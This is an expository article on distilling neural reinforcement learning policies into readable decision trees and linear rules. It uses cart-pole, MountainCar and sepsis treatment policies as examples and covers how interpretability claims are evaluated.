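# Distilling neural reinforcement learning policies into readable programs, and testing whether people understand them

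## Policies, neural networks and what "interpretable" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent can be in. The policy is usually a neural network, made up of thousands of numbers that don't show a reader why it chooses an action. In policy distillation, one response to this problem, a researcher trains a network and then fits a small program to the actions the network chooses. The program may be a decision tree, a list of if-then rules, a formula or some lines of code. Researchers hope that people can read, check and correct it. Experiments are needed to test whether they can, and the answer depends partly on what "read" means.

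### Reinforcement learning on one task

Cart-pole is a standard small test task. A hinge joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. Gymnasium, a software library of such tasks, defines a common version called *Cart Pole*. Its state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and earns a reward of 1. An episode (one attempt at the task) ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps (200 in an older version).

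A sample starting state in Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* has the cart about 0.012 units from the centre and the pole about 0.023 radians (1.3 degrees) from upright, with both moving slowly. The agent receives four numbers, the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and picks a push. It then receives the next four numbers and its reward, and picks again. The total reward over the episode is the return. Since each step earns a reward of 1, the return in cart-pole is the number of steps in the episode.

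Many algorithms work with a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward delayed by 100 steps counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

A policy, written π, takes a state s and gives an action a, so that π(s) = a. (Some policies give a probability for each action instead.) Two value functions describe how well an agent can expect to do under a policy:

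- V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows the policy.
- Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that.

Without discounting, V(s) in cart-pole is the expected number of steps left from state s. Q(s,a) is the expected number if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. Suppose the pole leans eight degrees to the right and is starting to fall. A push to the right moves the cart back under the pole, and its Q might be 300. A push to the left tips the pole further, and its Q might be 5. When the pole is upright and nearly still, the two values are almost equal, because the agent can correct either push on the next step. A wrong action can therefore end the episode quickly in some states and make almost no difference in others, which matters when one policy imitates another.

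### What is inside a neural policy

Stable-Baselines3 is a library of ready-made reinforcement learning algorithms. According to its *Policy Networks*, several of these algorithms by default use a network with two layers of 64 units for a task like cart-pole. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the four state numbers by its own four weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The units in the second layer do the same with the 64 results. Two output units then produce a score for each push, and the agent can take the push with the higher score.

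This policy contains 4,610 numbers. The first layer has 4 × 64 weights and 64 constants, or 320 numbers. The second has 64 × 64 weights and 64 constants, or 4,160. The output layer has 64 × 2 weights and 2 constants, or 130.

Anyone can print these numbers, and together they determine every action the agent takes. But reading them doesn't explain the agent's behavior, because hardly any of them means anything alone. A weight in the second layer multiplies a mixture of position, speed and angle that has no name, and its effect on the action depends on thousands of other weights. A person could do the computation by hand, with 4,480 multiplications per push and over two million for a full episode, but would learn only which pushes the network outputs.

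A much simpler policy can do this task. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) used a version of cart-pole in which the cart also has to move to the right. A decision tree with one test and two outcomes earned the full return of 200, the same as the network it came from. A tree of that size has the form "if this number is below that threshold, push left; otherwise push right". On the 500-step version, *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) reported an average return of 493.75 for trees with at most 16 outcomes and 492.62 for networks with two layers of 64 units, a difference well within the spread between runs. Cart-pole is one of the easiest such tasks, though, so these results don't show that small trees would do as well on harder ones.

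### Distillation, expert, student and fidelity

Vos and Verwer trained their trees directly on the reward, which is the less common approach. The usual training methods improve a network through many tiny adjustments to its weights. They don't suit a tree, because a small change to one threshold may abruptly change the action for a whole group of states. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, tested algorithms that learn a tree from reward by choosing its tests one at a time. The algorithms consistently failed, even on very simple tasks for which the best tree was known.

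Distillation avoids the problem by working in two steps. First, a neural network, called the expert, learns the task. The researcher then collects states, records which action the expert chooses in each, and fits a small program, called the student, to these pairs as one would fit any classifier. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) follows this method with a Stable-Baselines3 network as the expert, then prunes the resulting tree to make it smaller.

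The "expert" is the policy that the student copies, and it may not perform well. The networks that Vos and Verwer trained with the deep Q-network algorithm averaged only about 306 of the possible 500 steps on cart-pole, so a student of one of them would be copying a mediocre policy.

The most direct measure of the copy is fidelity, the share of states in which student and expert choose the same action:

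fidelity = (number of states in D where the two actions agree) / (number of states in D)

D is a specified set of states. Bastani and colleagues instead use a loss, which is 1 for each state where the actions differ and 0 where they agree. Fidelity is one minus the average loss.

The choice of D matters. A good cart-pole expert keeps the pole nearly upright, so states recorded while it acts contain few steep leans. A student could agree with the expert on 99 percent of those states and still choose a bad action when the pole leans ten degrees, which the student's own small errors may cause. Fidelity also gives every disagreement the same weight, even though Q values differ greatly from state to state. High fidelity is therefore weak evidence about the return the student will earn, and measuring that return requires running the student.

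### A readable policy, or an explanation of an unreadable one

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, drew a distinction the field still uses between transparent models, whose workings a person can see, and opaque models that people explain afterwards (post hoc). In one of Lipton's examples, from reinforcement learning, one model chooses the actions and a separate model turns states into verbal explanations of strategy. Because the second model learned from human players' explanations, its sentences can sound plausible and still misdescribe why the agent acted.

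A distilled tree can either replace the network or describe it. If it replaces the network, the tree is the policy, so its text is an exact account of what the agent does. Imperfect fidelity then means only that the agent behaves differently from the old network, not necessarily worse. If the network stays in control and the tree only describes it, the description is false in every state where the two disagree. Such a tree may be easy to read but wrong about the agent in the states where someone needs it to be right. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) takes this second approach, distilling the agent's policy into a tree and then extracting a description of the agent's behaviour from the tree.

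Researchers classify distillation differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and separates 54 works with inherently understandable policies from 34 that fit an understandable model to an opaque policy. The method of Bastani and colleagues, which produces a decision tree, is in the second group, but Kohler, Akrour and Preux describe it as an indirect way to get a policy that is transparent by construction. Saulières classifies the tree by how it was produced. For someone who has to rely on the tree, it seems more useful to ask whether the tree or the opaque policy is running.

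### Working out one action and taking in the whole policy

"Readable by construction" is still vague, and Lipton's most concrete version of it is simulatability. In the strict sense, a model is transparent if "a person can contemplate the entire model at once". Lipton also describes a person taking the input and the model's parameters and stepping through every calculation in reasonable time. These two requirements are equivalent for many models but not for decision trees, so Lipton suggested two kinds of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed to produce a single output.

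Lipton was writing about supervised learning and set reinforcement learning aside. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues applied the distinction to policies in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025). A person may want to work out the action for one state or to read the entire policy. Finding one action in a decision tree doesn't require reading the whole tree.

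A full decision tree of depth 10 has one test at the top, two below it, four below those, and so on for ten levels, for a total of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 tests. A single decision follows one path from top to bottom and uses only 10 of them. Each further level adds one test to the path but roughly doubles the size of the tree.

| Policy | To read all of it | To work out one action |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with one test | 1 test | 1 test |
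| Pong tree from Bastani and colleagues | 384 tests | at most 16 tests |
| Full tree of depth 10 | 1,023 tests | 10 tests |
| Full tree of depth 20 | 1,048,575 tests | 20 tests |
| Default network for cart-pole | 4,610 numbers | 4,480 multiplications |

The Pong tree plays the Atari game perfectly from a list of positions and speeds. A person can work out its next move with a pencil, but hardly anyone could hold its 384 tests in mind and say how it plays. Its makers wanted a policy that software could verify, and its size is no obstacle to that. With the network, following a single decision is about as hard as understanding the whole policy, since every action uses nearly every number in it. The deepest tree in the table is far longer than the network. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep enough tree may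 be less transparent than a compact network.

Which demand matters depends on the reader's question. An operator asking why the cart just moved left needs to read one path, while an engineer asking whether the cart ever moves left while the pole is falling right needs, in principle, to read them all. Unlike with a classifier, a person supervising an agent may also have to read the policy again at every step until the episode ends, as Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues point out, so even a ten-test path could mean 5,000 tests over a full episode of cart-pole. And a reader who can predict every push still can't tell from the tree alone whether the pole will stay up, because that also depends on the cart's physics.

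Using either count to measure interpretability also assumes that the tests themselves make sense. Lipton treats this as a separate property called decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A test such as "pole angle below 0.05" meets this requirement, but a threshold on the brightness of a single pixel usually doesn't, even in a short tree.

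### How to test a claim of interpretability

Counting tests involves no readers. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of interpretability into three levels according to who takes part and what they do.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests real users on the real task. If a policy recommends treatments, doctors use it, and the researcher measures whether the readable version helps them catch more of its errors. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim say the comparison should include explanations written by people as a baseline.

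*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can take part. In forward simulation, participants see the model and an input and predict the output. For cart-pole, they might see a tree and four numbers and predict which way the cart will go. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would need to change for the output to be different. Participants can also choose the better of two explanations, though a preference doesn't show that they understood either one. Forward simulation with the tree in view tests whether someone can work out one action. It is a much weaker test of whether they understand the whole policy, which would require questions about many states at once.

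*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher computes a proxy measure, such as the number of tests in a decision tree, and treats a better score as a sign of better readability. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or the measure.

That condition is easy to overlook. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* restricts itself to trees because, it says, human-subject studies have consistently found them more interpretable than neural policies. It cites a position paper by Freitas about classifiers and a work by Lipton, who, as noted above, denies that trees are intrinsically interpretable. Neither is a human-subject study comparing trees with neural policies. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025), which presents a method that evolves short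 rule lists for cart-pole and similar tasks, goes further, claiming that the form of the policy ensures "full interpretability".

Interpretability has no agreed definition against which to check such statements. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, but noted that there was little consensus. Eight years later, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues found no clear definition for policies, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept". Lipton advised anyone who claims interpretability to fix a specific meaning first. For a policy, that means at least naming the readers and what they should be able to do. An experiment could refute the claim that "nurses can work out this tree's recommendation for a given patient within a minute", but not the claim that "this tree is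 interpretable".

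## Deciding whether a task needs a readable policy

A readable policy takes extra work to build and may earn a lower return than a network, so not every task justifies one. Researchers often treat medicine as the obvious case for one. Kohler and colleagues begin their paper on learning trees from reward with the premise that medical models "ought to be interpretable", then move on to the algorithms. Sepsis treatment is a good test of that premise because researchers have built many reinforcement learning policies for it and argued at length about whether to trust them.

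### Sepsis as a reinforcement learning task

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's out-of-control response to an infection. Doctors give fluids through a vein to raise the patient's blood pressure. If that isn't enough, the patient is in septic shock, and doctors add vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that over 40 percent of patients with septic shock die in hospital and that the right balance of fluids and vasopressors is still debated.

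Doctors adjust both treatments repeatedly, and each dose changes the patient's condition before the next decision. The task resembles cart-pole in that respect. But an agent can't learn by trial and error on patients, so it has to learn from records of what doctors did (offline reinforcement learning). The outcome that matters, survival, may not be known until days after the decisions that affected it.

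The records can also mislead. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so a simple comparison makes the drugs look harmful. Severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. An analyst can adjust for recorded confounders, but Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistical test can show that the record contains them all.

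A doctor also cannot judge a recommended dose by the patient's outcome. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment recommendations, fluids and vasopressors strongly affect outcomes on average, but their effect on an individual patient is largely unknowable. The doctor is still responsible for the dose. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* argues that informed consent, moral accountability and legal liability all depend on knowing the relevant factors in a decision.

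### The AI Clinician

The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They started from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital and described each patient every four hours with 48 variables. They then clustered these descriptions into 750 groups and treated each group as a state. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if they died. The researchers estimated from the records how often each action moved patients from one state to another, ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the policy with the highest expected return.

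They then tested it on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The median estimate of the policy's value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The policy generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and would have raised vasopressor use from 17 percent of the time to 30 percent. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

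Komorowski and colleagues called the recommendations "clinically interpretable" because a separate model, trained to predict when patients would receive the two treatments, relied mainly on sensible clinical variables. The policy is a table with 750 rows. Once a computer has assigned a patient to a group, anyone can look up the action. But the group is only a cluster of points in dozens of dimensions, with no clinical name, so the table lacks what Lipton calls decomposability.

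### What old records can prove about a new policy

None of the doctors in those 128 hospitals was following the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened if they had been, a problem called off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each patient a weight:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / μ(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here μ(a|s) is the probability that doctors choose action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy does. The estimate averages the patients' outcomes using these weights. If the new policy always picks the same action in a given state, a single dose that differs from the policy's choice makes the product zero, and that patient's outcome doesn't count toward the estimate.

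Gottesman and colleagues measured how serious this is in a paper that appeared a few months before the AI Clinician's and shares three authors with it. They trained a similar policy with 750 patient groups and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals rather than 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action could be evaluated on only 167 patients. With one estimator, a policy of never giving either treatment seemed to do best, because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need neither.

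Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for the evaluation so that it took the recommended action 99 percent of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1 percent of the time. This keeps every patient in the estimate but helps little. If the 24 actions share the 1 percent equally, a single disagreement still divides a patient's weight by about 2,400, other things being equal.

The link between matching doses and low mortality is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose patients received and the dose recommended by their trained policy, by a random policy and by a policy of no treatment. All three plots were U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero, and the three plots for vasopressors were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses, and most dose levels in these policies were so low that patients who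 matched them received very little of the drug.

Learning from records can also produce dangerous recommendations. Jeter and colleagues (2019) criticised the AI Clinician for this in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises their reasoning. The usual treatments for severely ill patients have consistently poor results because the patients are so ill. A rare treatment may have a high estimated value that is mostly noise, and the algorithm may select it over the usual ones. In experiments by Gottesman and colleagues, learned policies similarly tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

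A doctor who could read such a policy would probably notice that mistake, even though the estimated value didn't reveal it. Gottesman and colleagues describe interpretability as a "fall-back" for when quantitative checks aren't available. This seems to be the best reason to want a readable policy in sepsis, where, unlike in cart-pole, nobody can run the policy thousands of times to see how it performs.

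### Readable treatment policies since 2025

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) built readable policies without a neural expert. They fitted decision trees to doctors' choices and then recommended the most common choice for each group of similar patients. For rheumatoid arthritis, where patients often stay on one drug for a long time, one tree predicts whether the patient will switch drugs, another predicts the new drug, and a third predicts the first prescription.

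The trees predicted doctors' choices about as well as a recurrent neural network that used each patient's full history. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the trees scored 94.9 for arthritis and the network scored 91.8. For sepsis, the network scored slightly higher, at 88.1 compared with 86.8 for the trees.

Matsson and colleagues also compared the resulting sepsis policy with policies from reinforcement learning. The last column of this table shows the effective sample size, roughly the number of patients whose outcomes determine the estimate.

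| Sepsis policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common choice, from trees | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest estimated value, but that estimate is unreliable because it rests on one or two patients. The trees' estimate is more trustworthy, but their small lead over the doctors is well within the variation between repeated runs. The arthritis result is stronger. The estimated disease activity score was about 1.8 points lower per treatment stage than under current practice, with an effective sample of 406 patients out of 779. Both results assume that the records contain every important confounder.

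The trees were easier to evaluate because they stayed close to what doctors already do. A network restricted in the same way would have the same advantage. The experiments also didn't test whether clinicians could use the trees.

A doctor may be able to memorise a tiny tree in a minute and still have too little evidence to follow it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, fitted a tree of depth 2, with at most three tests, to the choice between norepinephrine (the standard first vasopressor) alone and adding vasopressin or epinephrine. Among 2,415 patients in one database, they estimated that adding epinephrine lowered mortality by 9.7 percentage points. Among 568 patients in a second database, they estimated an increase of 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from a 26-point decrease to a 28-point increase. They present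 the tree as a summary of how the estimates vary between patients, not as a decision rule.

Strict distillation is rarer in this work. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, a study of heart failure, distils a model of individual treatment effects into trees with at most eight outcomes. The trees' tests use clinical units, as in "BUN ≤ 37.5 mg/dL", where BUN measures urea in the blood. However, the trees approximate the model without replacing it, and they cover a single treatment decision, so they aren't policies for a sequence of decisions.

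A short rule is practical because hospital staff can follow it without software. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on data from 14,453 patients to decide when to add vasopressin. Lesnick reports that the model recommended vasopressin for 87 percent of patients, while 31 percent received it in practice, and recommended starting it at a lower dose of norepinephrine (0.20 rather than 0.37 µg/kg/min). Patients whose treatment agreed with the model had lower odds of dying (adjusted odds ratio 0.81). *ABC'S of AI* advises caution because this benefit is larger than randomised trials of similar drugs suggest.

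*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that should give better evidence about when to start vasopressin. Hospitals alternate between starting it when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min and waiting until that dose reaches 0.4. The trial doesn't test the learned model, but it shows how easily one-line policies like these fit into an experiment with real patients.

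### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known general argument for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argued that an explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) applies this objection to distilled trees, though the objection affects only trees that describe a network, not trees that replace it.

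Rudin also argued that when the data consist of meaningful variables, careful work often produces a readable model about as accurate as a complex one. In one of Rudin's examples, a short rule list based on age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts have used. Rudin therefore proposed that nobody should deploy an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs equally well.

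The arthritis and sepsis trees fit this claim when judged by how well they predict doctors' choices. But Rudin was mainly discussing classifiers, whose accuracy anyone can measure on cases with known answers. Rudin's condition is hard to apply to sepsis policies because records rarely provide enough evidence to establish that two policies perform equally well. The same uncertainty weakens the case for the network, because nobody can show what patients would lose by using the tree.

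### Proven performance and false reassurance

The philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring readability in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and many treatments with a plausible mechanism turn out not to help. London concluded that carefully testing a system's accuracy for a specific use matters more than explaining how it works. This is a good argument where such testing is possible, but it offers little support for a policy whose only evidence is an estimate from old records.

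Good average performance can also hide failures. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. The model's recommendations had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions overall, but not in some groups of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. Doctors are most likely to want help with these complex cases.

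*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) describes a different kind of hidden problem. Gross trained a neural policy that reached the highest survival probability possible in a simulator built from about 17,000 patient records. Yet the policy relied mainly on the doses the patient had already received and much less on the patient's changing condition, a strategy that might fail outside the simulator. This problem wasn't visible in the survival probability. Gross found it with formal verification and tests of which inputs mattered, so inspecting a policy doesn't always require a readable one.

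Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam raised another objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They mainly criticized explanations of individual decisions, such as heat maps laid over X-rays. A heat map shows which part of the image influenced the model's output but not whether the model used that part sensibly, and a reader may assume that it did. They recommended thorough validation instead.

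A distilled tree can give people false confidence even when the tree itself runs as the policy. A tree that tests blood pressure and lactate looks medically sensible even if its thresholds come from confounded records. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites research suggesting that explanations help mainly when people can use them to check whether an answer is correct, and that they can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Answers are especially hard to check in sepsis.

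*Effects of explainable artificial intelligence in neurology decision support* (Gombolay et al., 2024) tested a decision-support system with about 80 neurology clinicians and a larger group from the general public. Each participant received recommendations with one randomly chosen type of explanation, such as a decision tree or a probability score, or with no explanation. The clinicians rated decision trees as more explainable than probability scores, but the type of explanation didn't predict how well participants performed. Participants who found the system more explainable tended to perform worse.

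This doesn't prove that clear explanations cause mistakes, because the researchers randomised the explanations, not the participants' opinions of them. People who are inclined to trust a system may both rate it highly and check it less. The study also tested single recommendations rather than a policy acting over time. Still, the result is a reason not to treat clinicians' ratings as evidence that a readable policy will improve their decisions.

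Doctors can sometimes correct bad advice without seeing the policy behind it. In the second part of their study, Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases. Those who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56.3 percent of the time, whereas always following the recommendation would have given 31.8 percent. When the advice was poor, many chose a nearby dose instead. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid did worse, at 42.9 percent. Unaided physicians scored 47.1 percent, and no format produced a significantly different score from theirs. The experiment varied how the advice appeared, so it doesn't show whether reading the policy would have helped.

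### What the law requires

For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act doesn't require a readable model, so a provider could try to meet these requirements with a neural network, good documentation and a well-designed interface.

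The Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, although its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, including emergency triage. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Software that recommends vasopressor doses would normally count as a medical device.

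*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) described its trees as consistent with legal criteria for interpretability and cited a guide to the EU's data protection law. That law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. By that reasoning, a tree with hundreds of tests probably wouldn't be enough either.

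US law gives developers an incentive to show the basis for a recommendation, because some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review that basis. Explicit policy rules may also help decision-makers defend their choices in a legal context, according to *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), a study of hepatitis C treatment.

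### Who will read the policy, when, and what they can do

Whether a task needs a readable policy depends on who will read the policy, how much time they will have, and whether they can act on what they find. These factors can differ even within one hospital.

A doctor at the bedside has little time. Physicians in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues took a median of 106 seconds per case. Because doctors can change the dose, they need to understand the reasons for each recommendation in terms they already use. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* asked for clinically meaningful explanations like this and didn't consider full transparency of the algorithm necessary.

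A hospital committee deciding whether to adopt the policy can spend weeks on it, and can reject it or send it back for correction. The committee needs to examine the whole policy, including what it does for rare and very sick patients. For sepsis, readability seems most valuable at this stage, because the committee could catch a recommendation to withhold treatment before it reached a patient. An investigator looking into a death needs the exact version of the policy that was running and the patient data it received. The investigation can't help that patient, but it may prevent another error.

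In other tasks, nobody can step in while the policy is running. A cart-pole agent acts 50 times a second, so a person could read its policy only before or after an episode. If failures do little harm and the simulator is accurate, people will learn more about the policy's performance by running it a million times than by reading it. Readability is more useful when testing is dangerous or unreliable, provided that someone has the time, knowledge and authority to correct or reject the policy.

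## Choosing the kind of program

A developer who needs a readable policy for a task has to choose a policy class, a family of policies with one form, such as linear formulas or decision trees. In the survey by Saulières, decision trees are the most common form, with 27 works, and equations are the least common, with 6. The usual reason for preferring trees to networks, given by Kohler and colleagues, is that a person can read a prediction from the root (the first test) to a leaf (an outcome). The popularity of trees doesn't show that people understand them best, and some policies that fit on one line as a formula need a long tree.

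### Linear policies

A linear policy gives each action a score and takes the action with the highest one. The score is a weighted sum of the state's features plus a constant:

yₐ = wₐ₁s₁ + wₐ₂s₂ + … + wₐₚsₚ + bₐ

Here s₁ to sₚ are the p features, and each action a has its own weights w and constant b. If the action is a number, such as a steering angle, a single weighted sum can give it directly.

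MountainCar, another standard test task, makes a good example. A car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. Its engine is too weak to climb directly, so the agent has to rock the car back and forth to build up speed. The position x runs from −1.2 to 0.6, with the goal at 0.5 and the bottom of the valley near −0.5. The velocity v runs from −0.07 to 0.07 and is negative when the car moves left. In their 2025 evaluation of distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues printed this linear policy for the task:

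```
y0 = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575     (push left)
y1 = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63     (don't push)
y2 = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054     (push right)
```

At x = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the agent pushes right. At the same position with v = −0.01, they are about 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left.

Each decision takes only six multiplications, but the strategy isn't obvious from the nine numbers. To judge how much a weight matters, a reader also has to know the range of its input. The weight on velocity is −30.830 and the weight on position is only 0.969, but v never exceeds 0.07, so the velocity term changes y0 by at most about 2.2, while the position term can change it by about 1.2.

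Subtracting one score from another is more informative. The agent prefers left to right when y0 is greater than y2:

y0 − y2 = 1.732x − 39.067v + 0.521 > 0

Solving for v gives a rule that a person can state: push left if the velocity is below 0.044x + 0.013, and otherwise push right. The threshold is about −0.022 at x = −0.8, zero at x = −0.3 and 0.013 at x = 0. So the agent pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, but reverses the push shortly before the car stops at the top of a swing. The "don't push" score is highest only when the car is already moving right quickly, above about 0.067 at x = −0.5 or 0.048 at x = 0.

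A reader has to do this algebra to see the strategy, and the work grows with the number of actions. Three actions give three pairs of scores to compare, while the 18 actions in some Atari games give 153.

Linear policies are also limited in what they can express, because the states in which a linear policy takes a given action always form a single convex region (one with no gaps or dents). A linear policy therefore can't brake when a car is too far left or too far right in its lane and accelerate in between, unless someone adds a feature such as the distance from the lane's centre.

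### Unfolding a policy

Software usually stores the MountainCar policy in a more compact form, with the weights in a matrix W and the constants in a list b:

```
action = argmax(W·s + b)
```

This line is short because the matrix product and the "argmax" (which picks the largest score) hide the arithmetic. Unfolding rewrites a policy as plain step-by-step code with no hidden operations. For the linear policy, the matrix product becomes the three score formulas above, and the argmax becomes ordinary comparisons:

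```
if y0 > y1 and y0 > y2: push left
else if y1 > y2: don't push
else: push right
```

Unfolding turns each test in a stored decision tree into an if-else statement, and each unit in a neural network into a line of arithmetic. It doesn't change the policy's actions, but it writes different classes of program in the same basic operations, so their lengths can be compared. Before unfolding, even a network with thousands of weights can be a single line.

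A loop that always runs three times unfolds into three copies of its contents, but one that runs once for every enemy on the screen has no fixed unfolded length, because the number of copies depends on the state. Writing out enough copies for the largest possible number of enemies would make the program look much harder than the original loop.

### Decision trees and oblique trees

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it can only draw boundaries parallel to the axes. The boundary between left and right in the MountainCar policy is slanted, and a tree has to approximate it with steps. The simplest version ignores position:

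```
if v < 0: push left
else: push right
```

A tree with three tests follows the slope more closely:

```
if x < −0.3:
    if v < −0.02: push left
    else: push right
else:
    if v < 0.018: push left
    else: push right
```

Over evenly spaced states, this second tree differs from the linear policy on whether to push left or right roughly half as often as the first tree does, but it fails at the task. If the car starts at rest at x = −0.5, the tree pushes it right, but the car passes −0.3 at a speed of only about 0.006, so the tree pushes it left. On the way down, the car's speed never exceeds about 0.01, below the 0.02 needed for a push to the left, so the tree pushes right and slows it. The car rocks between about −0.5 and −0.29 until the episode ends.

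The one-test tree always pushes in the direction of motion, so each swing goes higher. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, found essentially the same rule for a version of the task in which the agent also chooses how hard to push. They trained a network with one hidden unit, converted it into a program and simplified the result by hand. The program's average return was 92.8 before simplification and 92.2 after, both above the 90 that counts as solving the task.

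A tree can approximate almost any boundary with enough tests, but the number of tests can become unmanageable. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees built on 50 features with about 1,800 tests at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compares full trees of 3 to 31 tests with uneven trees, which grow only where needed. With enough tests, the uneven trees earned rewards closer to the neural network's than full trees of the same size did.

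An oblique tree can draw slanted boundaries because each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₚsₚ ≤ b

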